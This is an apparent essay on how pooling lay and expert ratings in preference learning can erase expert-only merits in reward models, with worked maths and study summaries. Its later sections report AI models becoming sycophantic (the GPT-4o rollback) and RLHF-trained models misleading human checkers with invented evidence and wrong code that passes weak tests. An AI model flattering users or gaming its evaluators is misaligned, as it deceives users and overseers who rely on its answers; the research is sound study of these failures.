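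Those figures come from comparisons where a judge made the same choice after the two answers swapped places. The judges changed their choice in 24% to 45% of comparisons after the swap, so the order of the answers affected them more than the choice of human pool affected their scores. When Jha counted every comparison, the lean towards the crowd shrank to between 2.2 and 4.3 points, and for two judges the margin of error extended to zero. The judges may have learned crowd preferences from their training data, but Jha had no record of where that data came from.

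*Whose Gold?* is a preprint by one independent researcher, and a pool of two raters is a small sample of any group. MultiPref's experts were annotators who had passed a screening, a much lower standard than years of practice in a craft. The difference between a crowd worker and a practised translator of poetry could be much larger.

### Merits that leave little trace in lay ratings

In an earlier study of stories, lay ratings were much closer to random with respect to quality. *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* (Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer, 2021) used 200 prompts from a Reddit writing forum, each with a fragment of a story by a person and one by GPT-2, a 2019 language model whose stories soon drifted away from the prompt. Three workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks, rated each fragment from 1 to 5. Three English teachers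 rated all 400. The researchers told neither group that a machine had written half of the fragments.

The table shows the average score for the human stories minus the average for GPT-2's. The first row gives ranges because crowd workers rated the human stories on three different days.

| Raters | Grammar | Coherence | Relevance to prompt | Likability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers who saw one kind of story | −0.08 to 0.06 | 0.10 to 0.29 | 0.02 to 0.27 | −0.05 to 0.31 |
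| Crowd workers who saw both side by side | 0.01 | 0.44 | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| English teachers | −0.06 | 0.65 | 1.28 | 0.73 |

Crowd workers who saw one kind of story at a time rated human-written and GPT-2 stories almost the same. The teachers also rated the two kinds separately, a week apart, but found clear differences in everything except grammar, which GPT-2 handled well. Three more teachers, hired through a freelance site, found the same differences.

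When crowd workers saw both stories together, the gap between their ratings of the two was about two thirds as large as the teachers' gap. This suggests that many workers could see the difference once they had a second story for comparison, which is encouraging for preference learning because it also uses side-by-side comparisons. The teachers said they needed 10 to 20 stories to settle their standards, while most workers rated only one or two. Inattention also played a part. On average, about 42% of the ratings came from workers whose median time per story was under 40 seconds, and one worker's median was 13 seconds.

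So the near-random scores that Karpinska and colleagues found probably reflect the conditions the raters worked under more than an inability to see the stories' merit. GPT-2's faults were also glaring by current standards. Most readers can tell that a story has strayed from its premise if they read it, but the experiment doesn't show how well they would detect a subtler fault.

For *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) collected 2,991 Reddit posts by people who were venting or seeking advice. They had GPT-5.6 reply to each post three times, once with no special instructions, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist. They measured how much each reply soothed the writer, offered another way to see the situation, and endorsed the writer's account of what had happened and who was in the wrong. Both personas soothed more than the default. The friend persona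 also endorsed the writer's account more than the default and offered fewer new perspectives, while the therapist persona endorsed it less and offered more.

By majority vote, lay raters identified only 60% of the cases of endorsement that two clinically trained raters had both confirmed, although they correctly cleared 86% of the replies without endorsement. They also rated the personas as about equally helpful and desirable. One possible reason is that endorsement had almost no correlation with soothing (0.04 across 8,930 replies), so a rater who rewards warmth will choose almost at random with respect to endorsement, however carefully they read.

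It is less certain that endorsement is a fault. Chi and colleagues argue that it could harden a distressed person's view of events and make a conflict worse, but they examined single replies and did not measure harm. Some writers are also right about who wronged them. The clinicians were better at noticing what the reply did, but their training doesn't settle what a particular person needed to hear. The AI judges in Chi's study agreed substantially with the clinicians, unlike those Jha tested. They scored named behaviours against a written guide, whereas Jha asked for an overall preference.

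Crowd workers judge empathy only modestly better than chance. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), crowd workers and experts rated the same 21 components of empathy. Their agreement had a median weighted kappa of 0.33, a measure that gives partial credit for near misses. The crowd workers gave higher average scores than the experts on 18 of the 21 components. The study suggests that people without training in the relevant frameworks rely on how a message makes them feel. If so, that feeling is an imperfect proxy for what the experts saw, since the crowd workers' ratings still carry some information about it.

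### Features that lead raters away from the merit

Translation allows a cleaner comparison, because lay and professional raters scored the same texts on the same scale. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) gathered ten translations each of news articles from a 2020 translation competition, most by machines and some by people. Crowd workers and professional translators scored every segment from 0 to 6, with the original beside it. Another group of professionals marked each error and its severity, and their ranking of the ten versions mostly matched that of the professionals who gave scores.

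The professionals ranked all three human translations from English into German above every machine translation, with average scores of 5.16, 4.90 and 4.32, against 3.95 for the best machine. The crowd workers agreed about the top two but ranked the other human translation fifth, behind two machine translations. Linguists had produced that human translation by rewording an existing one as heavily as they could. Freitag and colleagues say its low rank supports the view that crowd workers prefer literal translations, which are easier to check against the original.

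If the workers did follow literalness, it was usually a good guide to quality. Across all ten German versions, the rank correlation between the crowd's order and the professionals', calculated from the published averages, is 0.94, where 1 would mean identical orders. Literalness apparently accompanied quality in nine versions and conflicted with it in the tenth. A company that looked only at the overall correlation would miss this, and would penalise translators who depart from the wording to get the meaning right.

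The correlation falls to 0.33 for translation from Chinese into English. The professionals again ranked the human translations highest, but the crowd ranked a machine translation first and one of the human translations seventh. The crowd's ratings look nearly random with respect to quality. Its ten averages all lay between 4.83 and 5.11, close enough that chance could have decided much of the order.

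The competition's own ratings for Chinese were even less accurate. Its organisers showed crowd workers a human translation for comparison but not the Chinese original. The workers ranked the other human translation last of the nine versions they rated, and their ranking correlated negatively with the one based on professionals' error counts. Without the original, raters can judge only how closely a text resembles the translation they are shown, so the organisers had in effect built a proxy feature into the task.

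Most of the automatic scoring programs that Freitag and colleagues tested matched the professionals' error counts more closely than the competition's human ratings did. As Gehrmann argues, such programs do much the same job as reward models, so a developer who trains a reward model on poor human ratings could get one that is less accurate than an existing program.

Some earlier studies supported using crowd workers to rate translations. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) points out that those studies used older, weaker systems, so their findings may not apply to newer ones. Anyone can tell a garbled sentence from a clear one, but when every version is fluent, the remaining differences are in meaning and tone, which are harder for lay raters to judge. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate generated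 text, cites similar evidence that crowd workers tend to judge a text more by its form than its content.

Ease of reading seems to have misled lay readers of poetry in the way the invented poem suggests. *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (Davis, 2024) examines an experiment by Brian Porter and Edouard Machery, who chose five lesser-known poems by each of ten poets, including Chaucer, Dickinson and Plath. They asked ChatGPT-3.5 for short poems in the style of each poet and kept the first five it produced. According to Nature Asia, 696 people then rated poems on qualities such as beauty, rhythm and originality. Those who had no information about authorship rated ChatGPT's poems more highly than the human poets'. People who believed that an AI had written a poem rated it lower, whoever the real author was, so both the label and the text affected the ratings.

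Porter and Machery's explanation is that the AI poems were more straightforward. In a separate experiment, participants guessed whether a human or an AI had written each poem, and they complained more often that the human poems didn't make sense. Their guesses were slightly worse than chance, which is what a misleading clue would produce. Davis shows that verse form was a better clue. Excluding one imitation that copied Chaucer, 42 of the 49 AI poems were in four-line stanzas, nearly all with simple rhymes. A rule based on verse form alone correctly identifies about 88% of both the AI and the human poems.

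The experiment is weaker evidence about expertise than the headlines implied, because it had no expert group and 90% of the participants read poetry a few times a year or less. Those who reported more experience were no better at guessing which poems were AI-generated. The judgement that the human poems are superior rests on the poets' reputations and on critics like Davis, who is a computer scientist. Davis concedes that a taste for a cheerful, shallow poem may be reasonable, and that readers might have been kinder to Robert Frost or A. E. Housman. Readers' preference for easy poems therefore conflicted with merit partly because Porter and Machery chose difficult poets. The AI poems also came from ChatGPT-3.5, which is long out of date, and later researchers have compared lay and expert readers' responses to models trained on particular authors.

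Some study of literature may not prevent this kind of mistake. In the 1920s the critic I. A. Richards gave his students thirteen poems without naming the poets. In George Orwell's account, which Davis quotes, several students praised what Orwell considered bombast by Alfred Noyes, while a sonnet by John Donne got a cold reception. One student called a poem by Gerard Manley Hopkins the worst they had ever read. Orwell suspected that most of them would have revered Donne if they had seen his name. If so, their usual admiration for him would be a response to prestige. Richards's experiment doesn't show whether more practised readers would have done better.

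### Judgements that most people can make

Lay raters can match experts when they can see what they are being asked to judge. Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008), in *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, gave Mechanical Turk workers five simple language tasks that experts had already done, and collected ten answers to every question. In one task, workers rated how strongly each of 100 news headlines expressed anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise. A single worker's ratings had an average correlation of 0.42 with the experts' ratings, compared with 0.58 for another expert's. Averaging four workers' ratings was enough to match one expert overall. Two workers were enough for sadness and nine for surprise, but ten fell just short for fear.

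The other tasks gave similar results. When workers judged whether one sentence followed from another, their majority vote was right 89.7% of the time. Experts on the same kind of question agree with one another 91% to 96% of the time. In 177 passages containing the word "president", the workers' majority disagreed with the experts' answer about its meaning only once. In that case, the workers voted nine to one that "the Egyptian president" was a head of state, while the experts' answer was that he ran a company.

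These workers show none of the three behaviours to any great extent. They could see the property in question, and their scattered mistakes mostly averaged out. If five raters are each right 70% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 84% of the time. Pooling doesn't help with the readers who follow ease of reading. When the easier translation is the more faithful one in only 30% of pairs, a large enough group of these readers will almost always pick the easier one and so be right about 30% of the time. A single such reader was right in 34% of cases, so adding more makes the result slightly worse.

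Snow and colleagues chose tasks that non-experts would find natural and could learn quickly, and they paid $25.82 for 21,690 answers. Their results support using lay labels for judgements of that sort, but not for every question about the same material. Most people can tell that a headline is sad, but the crowd workers who judged empathy had to apply distinctions that the experts had learned in training. Even within one task, the suitability of lay raters can depend on which quality they are judging. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* cites work which found crowd workers suitable for judging several qualities of a text, but not whether it was useful or repeated itself. In a preference comparison, a rater gives one overall verdict, which may combine good judgements of some of these qualities with guesses about others.

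## What happens to expert judgements when they are pooled

Researchers could compare lay and expert raters because they kept the two groups' answers separate. When a company pools its comparisons, how much the result reflects the experts' judgement depends on how many experts there are and how everyone else votes.

### Five experts in a hundred

Suppose a share $e$ of the raters are experts, who prefer translation B with probability $p$. The rest are lay raters, who prefer B with probability $q$. If the company picks raters at random, the chance that any one comparison goes to B is

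$$P = ep + (1-e)q$$

The Bradley–Terry model turns this into a score gap of $\ln\frac{P}{1-P}$ in B's favour, which is positive only if $P$ is above one half. So with a single pair of outputs and plenty of votes, the reward model ranks B first only if

$$ep + (1-e)q > \tfrac{1}{2}, \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad e\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right) > (1-e)\left(\tfrac{1}{2} - q\right)$$

In the second version, the left side is the experts' lean towards B multiplied by their share of the pool, and the right side is the lay raters' lean away from B multiplied by their share.

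In this example, experts make up 5% of the raters and choose B 95% of the time. A reward model fitted only to their comparisons would put B ahead by 2.94. The table shows the result of adding the other 95% of raters.

| Lay raters choosing B ($q$) | All raters choosing B ($P$) | B's score minus A's |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 61.75% | 0.48 |
| 50% | 52.25% | 0.09 |
| 47.6% | 50% | 0 |
| 40% | 42.75% | −0.29 |

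At $q = 0.5$, the lay raters are effectively choosing at random. B still wins, but the gap has shrunk from 2.94 to 0.09. The company would need about 1,900 comparisons to distinguish a lead that small from an even split at the usual 95% confidence level. With experts alone, it would usually need about six. Experts make up only a twentieth of the pool, so the lead they give B shrinks to a twentieth of its size. The number of comparisons needed is inversely proportional to the square of the lead, so it rises by a factor of 400.

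Nobody collects 1,900 votes on one pair of poems, but a reward model can learn to recognize a merit from votes on many different pairs. In a dataset of 100,000 comparisons, a merit that separated the two outputs in 2% of pairs would come up 2,000 times, which is about enough. One that separated them in 0.1% of pairs would come up only 100 times, too few to distinguish the experts' preference from noise.

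At $q = 0.4$, the share of lay readers who chose B in the original example, the order reverses and B falls behind. The tipping point is about $q = 0.476$, so lay support 2.4 percentage points below an even split is enough to cancel the experts' preference for B. Even if the experts were unanimous, the tipping point would only fall to 0.474. If lay support stayed at 40%, the company would need experts to make up more than 18% of the pool to put B back in front.

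Random errors by lay raters therefore only weaken the experts' signal, which more data can recover. But a slight bias shared by lay raters overturns the signal, and collecting more data then makes the wrong answer look more certain. The crowd workers' apparent preference for literal translations would be enough to do this if it shifted their choices by three points. Careless raters may also be biased. In the harm ratings that Ghafouri and colleagues analysed, the most inconsistent annotators were systematically more permissive than the consistent ones, so a company can't assume that erratic answers will cancel out.

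### A jury with a shared blind spot

The Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 gives a reason to expect pooling to help. Suppose each member of a jury has the same chance, above one half, of choosing correctly between two options, and the members err independently. As the jury grows, the chance that its majority is right rises towards certainty. *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (Shteingart, Marom and colleagues, 2020) gives a short proof of the theorem and relates it to how machine learning combines many weak models into an accurate one.

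Raters in a mixed pool aren't equally competent, but if the company draws them at random, every vote has the same chance $P$ of going to B. If lay raters are equally likely to choose either option, B wins a majority about 67% of the time with 101 raters and about 92% of the time with 1,001. If lay raters choose B with probability $q = 0.4$, a larger pool makes the experts' choice less likely to win. B's chance of a majority falls from 7% with 101 raters to about two in a million with 1,001.

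People reading a single pair of poems can vote independently and still lean the same way. Their votes are dependent across pairs, because they tend to make mistakes on the same ones. For example, the readers who followed ease of reading were right on 74% of pairs. By Condorcet's formula, the majority of a jury of 101 such readers would almost always be right, but because their mistakes overlap, it would be right on only about 80% of pairs.

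*Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists independence among the conditions of Condorcet's jury theorem and warns that correlated errors and shared biases can reverse the majority's advantage. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulates panels of 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time. When all 14 are wrong together, anyone relying on the panel sees full agreement. This would happen about once in 20 million questions if the advisers were independent, but it happened about once in 2,000 with a correlation of 0.2 and about once in 66 with a correlation of 0.5.

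*Aggregating Correlated Estimations with (Almost) no Training* (2023) notes that experts who have a common background, or who have already discussed the question, may also share a bias that the method of combining their answers does not account for. Five translators who trained under one teacher are closer to one independent opinion than to five. The pooling inequality predicts whose preference will win, but a $p$ of 0.95 is not in itself evidence that B is the better poem.

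### When there are more than two translations

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives a more general account of pooling. It uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is not an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity or the criterion the rater was following. Because the reward model receives only two poems and a winner, it has to fit choice probabilities averaged over everyone who might have voted. The share $P$ is such an average for a pool with two kinds of rater.

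With unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, the fitted scores provably rank outputs by their Borda count, which is an output's average chance of beating another output. The name comes from an election rule. Stanford's textbook chapter *Aggregation* explains that each voter ranks all the candidates, and a candidate earns a point for every rival ranked below it.

The Borda count and the majority always agree when there are only two outputs, but they can disagree when there are three. Suppose the company adds translation C, a clumsier version of A with the same rhymes, which every reader ranks below A. Half of the lay readers and 5% of the translators care most about rhyme and rank the three A, C, B. Everyone else ranks them B, A, C. B then gets 52.25% of the votes against A and the same share against C, so its average is 52.25%. A gets 47.75% against B and 100% against C, an average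 of about 74%. The reward model therefore scores A highest, even though a majority prefers B to either of the others.

Adding C gave A an easy win but provided no new information about A and B. A language model that mostly writes rhymed drafts would supply many translations like C, so a merit that only experts can see can lose out even where the lay raters are evenly split.

More encouragingly, Siththaranjan's team also shows that the fitted scores will keep the outputs in order of average value if raters' valuations vary around each output's average independently and in the same way for every output. Carelessness that affects all translations alike meets this condition, but a taste for rhymes that only some readers have does not, because it shifts their valuations of A and C together and leaves their valuation of B unchanged.

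According to Stanford, DPO also follows the Borda count under ideal conditions, but it can stop doing so if a company collects too many comparisons of some kinds of response. The outcome also depends on which annotators judge which pairs. A company that sent all its translated verse to translators would have $e$ close to 1 for those comparisons, even if it employed few translators.

### Strong preferences and weak ones

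Comparisons also leave out how much each rater cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college admissions chatbot used mostly by students from high-income families. These students would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so RLHF trains the chatbot to mention it less. Suppose that 80% of students lose one unit of value from an irrelevant paragraph about the grant and 20% gain twenty. Including the paragraph benefits students by 3.2 units on average, but four in five prefer the answer without it. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when comparisons depend on hidden context, such as family income, no deterministic method can always rank options by their average value, even with unlimited data.

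How much value can a company lose this way? Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, answer with a worst-case ratio that they call distortion. It divides the best average utility a policy could have achieved by the average utility that a training method delivers. They assume that each user values every output somewhere between 0 and 1, and prefers B to A with probability $\sigma(k(u_B - u_A))$. A larger $k$ means that users' choices follow their utilities more closely. If each user makes one comparison and there are many outputs, no method can guarantee a distortion below

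$$\frac{k}{2} \cdot \frac{1+\exp(-k)}{1-\exp(-k)}$$

At $k = 5$ this is about 2.5.

The proof uses a population in which a few people care intensely. 5% of users value B at 1 and every other translation at 0, while the remaining 95% value B at 0 and every other translation at about 0.021. With $k = 5$, the minority chooses B over any rival 99.3% of the time and the majority chooses it 47.4% of the time, so the pooling formula gives a $P$ of exactly one half. Each user values all the other translations equally, so comparisons between them also split evenly. B's average utility is 0.05 and each rival's is about 0.02, but the data don't distinguish B from the rest.

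Nash learning from human feedback does meet this limit. It looks for a policy that no other permitted policy would beat on average in head-to-head comparisons. RLHF and DPO can do worse. Gölz and colleagues show that the distortion of both methods is at least roughly $k$ for large $k$, about twice the limit, even when developers let the policy drift freely from the starting model. When developers restrict the drift, the distortion can grow exponentially. In the example behind that result, the scores of two rarely compared outputs depend mostly on how each fared against the same third output, which the restricted policy can hardly ever produce. The policy then has to choose between the two using scores that put them in the wrong order.

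Real losses may be much smaller than these worst cases. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) describes a result by Oko and colleagues (2026) in which the distortion of RLHF grows only in proportion to $k$. This holds if developers draw both outputs in each comparison independently from the starting model and cap extreme scores before training the policy.

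Distortion measures satisfaction, and it assumes that people's choices reflect what is good for them, apart from some noise. That assumption fits a translator who cares intensely about B, but not the parent who prefers a warm answer containing an unsafe dose, because that choice goes against what the parent wants most. The bounds don't apply when raters misjudge their own interests, so the loss could be larger for fact-dependent and discernment-dependent values.

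### Whether a crowd knows what its members know

Some political theorists are more hopeful about pooled judgement. According to Nguyen's summary, Hélène Landemore argues that cognitively diverse groups outperform uniform ones because they combine their members' knowledge. If so, the public might be an expert on everything, since someone in it knows about each subject.

Nguyen replies that a group can use its diversity only if it can recognise a good solution when a member finds one. Where recognising the solution takes expertise, he says, a simple vote makes the public "an aggregate non-expert", because most people are non-experts on most things. Deliberation can help if the experts have time to explain their reasons. But no realistic meeting would be long enough for climatologists to teach everyone the statistics, climatology and computer modelling needed to understand why a climate model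 is convincing.

The pooling inequality gives Landemore more support than Nguyen's phrase suggests. If there were twenty fields, with a different 5% of the public expert in each, and voters chose at random outside their own field, a large enough vote would favour the experts' answer in all twenty, even though 95% of voters would know nothing useful about any given question. Diversity can also help produce the balance this requires. If some lay readers are too fond of rhyme and just as many are too fond of plain words, their leanings cancel and $q$ is one half.

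Nguyen is right wherever the non-experts' leanings don't cancel out, and here a net lean of 2.4 points is enough. Such a lean seems far more likely than a perfect balance in fields where the surface of a work is easy to like and its merit is hard to see. Even Landemore's best case is weak for preference learning, because a reward model has to estimate how much better one output is than another, whereas an election needs only a winner. A gap of 0.09 preserves the direction of the experts' judgement but loses nearly all of its strength.

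Deliberation may have less to accomplish than the climate example implies, since lay voters don't need to become experts. In the poem case, changing the minds of about eight lay readers in a hundred would raise $q$ from 0.40 to 0.48 and put B ahead. A good explanation of the double meaning might well do that, but in ordinary preference collection the translators can't give one because each rater votes alone.

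### What a model could keep if it knew who was voting

If the company recorded whether a translator or a lay reader made each comparison, it could give the reward model that label as an input. With $q$ at 0.4, the model would then learn a gap of 2.94 in B's favour for translators and 0.41 in A's favour for lay readers. This would need no extra votes, because the 1,900 comparisons that are just enough to detect the pooled lead already include about 95 from translators, and about six would be enough to establish what translators prefer.

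Anthropic's preference dataset contains some comparisons in which raters chose the more helpful answer and others in which they chose the more harmless one. Siththaranjan's team trained reward models on each part and on the two combined, then tested them on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The helpfulness model scored the harmful answer higher 52.4% of the time, the harmlessness model 3.7% and the combined model 25.1%. Pooling therefore lost much of the safety judgement in the data. Training only on the harmlessness comparisons preserved it, but the resulting model was no better than chance at identifying which answers to ordinary questions were helpful.

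Even when nobody has recorded the context, a reward model can estimate how widely valuations of an output vary. In distributional preference learning, the model gives each output a range of possible scores instead of a single number. Ranking answers by the low end of that range cut one such model's preference for harmful answers from 32.1% to 13.4%, with no loss of accuracy on helpfulness. A similar model might rank translation A lower because a few raters strongly dislike it. But it couldn't distinguish translators from people clicking carelessly, so it would also penalize a fine poem that a few careless raters disliked.

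*PrefMoE* (2026) describes another design, in which a reward model divides comparisons among several sub-networks. In simulated control tasks, its performance held up as the researchers spread a fixed number of comparisons over more annotators, while three other models got worse. This suggests a model can keep conflicting standards separate to some extent, but the tasks did not involve language or expert judgement.

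In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) argues for fitting the model to each user. If 60% of annotators like direct answers and 40% like careful caveats, a model trained on their pooled preferences learns to be direct with everyone. Pooling also removes the difference between experts, who tend to want precise terminology and technical depth, and beginners, who tend to want familiar ideas.

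Brodkey and colleagues tested a version of this with groups in place of individuals, using 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They gave each learning method one simulated comparison per person and measured distortion separately for six overlapping groups. A distortion of 1 means that a group is as satisfied as it would be with the best single mix of coffees for that group, and higher values mean less satisfaction. Under ordinary Nash learning, which serves everyone the same mix, the worst-served group averaged 1.28. A method that was given people's group memberships reduced this to 1.08. Serving all four coffees equally often gave 1.12, so the worst-served group was worse off under ordinary Nash learning than if the comparisons had been ignored.

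The groups that gained most included people who rated their own coffee expertise at four or lower, so in this case pooling had disadvantaged the novices. Brodkey and colleagues call the study exploratory. They had looked at the data beforehand and chose some groups because those groups' tastes differed from the majority's.

Giving novices the coffee they enjoy seems right, because nobody else has a better claim to say what they should drink. In medicine, giving people what similar users prefer could leave a parent with a warm answer that recommends an unsafe dose. A reward model trained on data that records who made each comparison can also predict which answer paediatricians would choose, but this can protect the parent only if the company uses that prediction when answering people who aren't paediatricians.

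## What training does with a value the reward model barely registers

After pooling, a reward model may give what experts value only a small positive weight, or a small negative one. This can do harm in training even though the model still ranks many pairs of outputs sensibly. Training favors whatever scores highest, so it can sacrifice a quality with a small weight for others that raise the score more.

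### Polish and merit on one budget

Suppose a translation has two qualities, surface polish $s$ and a value $v$ that only experts perceive. The reward model gives it the score

$$r = a\,s + b\,v$$

The policy can't have as much as it likes of both, because every line it bends to make a rhyme leaves less freedom to keep the double meaning. A simple way to express this limit is a budget, $s^2 + v^2 = 1$. The policy can reach $s = 0.8$ and $v = 0.6$, for example, but it can't bring both to 1. A negative $v$ stands for a translation that spoils the double meaning. The highest-scoring policy divides the budget in proportion to the weights:

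$$s = \frac{a}{\sqrt{a^2+b^2}}, \qquad v = \frac{b}{\sqrt{a^2+b^2}}$$

The score gaps from the pooled poem votes can serve as rough values of $b$, with $a$ set to 1. When only translators voted, the gap was 2.94, which gives a $v$ of 0.95. Adding lay raters who chose at random cut both the gap and $v$ to 0.09. Training a model that started with $s = 0.8$ and $v = 0.6$ would then raise its score from 0.85 to 1.00 while destroying most of its expert value. When only 40% of lay raters chose B, the gap was −0.29, which gives a $v$ of −0.28, so training rewards the policy for damaging the double meaning.

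The usual test of a reward model could miss this. Suppose polish and expert value deserve equal weight, so the ideal policy has $s$ and $v$ both at 0.71. A reward model with $b = 0.09$ would still pick the better output in about 78% of pairs, if the differences between outputs are spread evenly in every direction. The policy trained on it would have about an eighth of the ideal $v$. Its overall quality, with both merits weighted equally, would still be 77% of the maximum, and nearly all the loss would be in the merit that lay raters can't see.

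A circular budget is a fairly favorable assumption for small weights. With a straight one, $s + v = 1$, the best policy puts everything into the quality with the larger weight, so $v$ is zero whenever $b$ is below $a$. Making the model more capable also raises $v$ only slowly. Doubling its abilities, so that $s^2 + v^2 = 4$, would raise the best $v$ only from 0.09 to 0.18.

Developers penalize the policy for drifting from the starting model. In this example, the penalty can be $\beta/2$ times the squared distance from the starting point. Without it, $v$ falls from 0.6 to 0.09. With $\beta = 1$, $v$ falls only to 0.36, and with $\beta = 0.1$ it falls to 0.14. The penalty can preserve some expert value that the model learned from its original training text, but it can't add any that the model never had.

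All this depends on the two qualities competing, and often they don't. Correcting an unsafe dose doesn't have to make an answer to a worried parent colder, and correcting a mistranslated name doesn't have to spoil a rhyme. If $s$ and $v$ can each reach 1 independently, the best policy without a drift penalty takes both to 1 for any positive $b$, even 0.09. With the penalty and $b = 0.09$, $v$ rises from 0.6 to only 0.69 when $\beta = 1$, but it reaches 1 when $\beta = 0.1$. A negative $b$ pushes $v$ down whether or not the qualities compete.

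### Small tilts in real reward models

*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) proposes the same mechanism for antithesis, the stylistic habit of setting one claim against another. It argues that a slight preference among raters could become a strong habit after training. To isolate that preference, the study gives reward models pairs of sentences that differ only in the contrasting clause. In some pairs, a neutral clause of the same length replaces it. A developer could estimate $b$ for double meanings in a similar way if translators wrote the pairs.

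The weight can also change sign from one prompt to the next. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) took prompts in which a user states something false and generated 128 replies to each, half with an instruction to agree and half with an instruction to correct the mistake. Public reward models then scored the replies. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing replies had the higher average score. The policy responds to each prompt separately, so it can learn to agree with users on those prompts and correct them on the rest. A developer who looked only at the average over all prompts might miss this and conclude that the reward favours accuracy.

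OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began rolling it back three days later because it was sycophantic. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI says that the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The update made several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

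The budget example shows how adding a reward can reduce candour even when the old reward stays in place. Let $v$ now stand for candour and $s$ for agreeableness, with $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$. The best $v$ is 0.45. If a new signal raises $a$ to 2 and leaves $b$ unchanged, the best $v$ falls to 0.24.

Before the release, some of OpenAI's testers, whom it describes as experienced model designers, reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company released it anyway because the formal evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. It later called this the wrong decision. The testers were experts of a kind, but the case is only partial evidence about expertise. The account is OpenAI's own early assessment, and it doesn't separate the effect of user ratings from that of the other changes. Two days of wider use and feedback also made the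 fault clear to everyone else, perhaps because flattery is easier to spot over many replies than in one.

### When the raters can't check the answer

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how such training affects the people judging the outputs. It used two models, both small even for 2024. The first chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and 35 freelance readers had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The second wrote programs, which ten students of computing or electronics had ten minutes to check. The first model was trained with one of two reward models, fitted either to judgements of similar arguments or to general chatbot preferences. The second was rewarded for passing two easy tests, which stood in for the simple tests people tend to write.

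Training raised the share of outputs that raters approved by between 6 and 14 percentage points, but hardly raised the share that were correct. In the reading task, the share of wrong answers that raters accepted rose from 41% to 65% with the specialised reward model and from 47% to 70% with the general one. In programming it rose from 30% to 48%, even though the students spent slightly longer on each program. The trained reading model invented evidence more convincingly and contradicted itself less. The trained programs were harder to follow, and some wrong ones passed every test the students wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness directly, the outputs became more accurate and misled people far less often.

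These results now need a large caveat. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found from the code that neither of the reward models for the reading task saw the passage. The policy saw so little of it that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. They reran the version with the general reward model, giving both the policy and the reward model the full passage, switching to a newer language model and prompting it to reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they truncated the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. They didn't repeat the human study or rerun the programming task, where the software had also truncated about a third of the prompts.

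In *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a forum version of the critique, Wen's team replies that such cuts are common in training software and that hiding the passage imitates raters who have no time to check a long text. I think the critics are right that a careful developer would treat both as bugs, which makes the reading results poor evidence about RLHF in general.

The results are better evidence about the narrower case of a merit that the reward model can't perceive at all. A reward model without the passage is like a reader who doesn't know the poem's original language. It can judge how persuasive an argument sounds but not whether it is true, so $b$ is close to zero and training improves persuasion. But the policy usually couldn't have found the right answer either, so the experiment doesn't show it losing accuracy it could have achieved. The corrected run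 looks more like the exception, in which the qualities don't compete. With the passage available, the right answer is probably also the easiest to defend, so accuracy and persuasiveness can rise together.

### Where raters disagree

Raters will disagree about many values with small weights. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 ratings for each of 750 answers to open-ended requests, such as a request for a metaphor about time, and 25 preferences for each of 500 pairs of answers. They compared the average ratings with the scores of six leading reward models. The scores tracked the averages less closely for answers that raters disagreed about, and also for answers of similar average quality. Jiang and colleagues suspect that developers train reward models mostly on clearer cases.

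Some of this drop would appear even with a good reward model. Strong disagreement tends to put an answer's average rating near the middle of the scale, so contested answers have similar averages and there is little variation for any score to track. The study therefore shows that reward models are less informative about contested answers, but not how much of this is due to flaws in the models. It also compared answers by how much people disagreed, without separating experts from lay raters, so it can't show whose opinions the scores failed to reflect.

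A poor score for a contested answer matters more once a policy trains on that score. If people like two answers equally but the reward model scores one slightly higher, the policy can learn to give that one nearly every time. Jiang and colleagues found this kind of convergence in real models. When they asked each of 25 models for 50 metaphors about time, the results fell into two main clusters, a larger one of time as a river and a smaller one of time as a weaver. They leave the cause open, as it could also be shared training text or data generated by other models.

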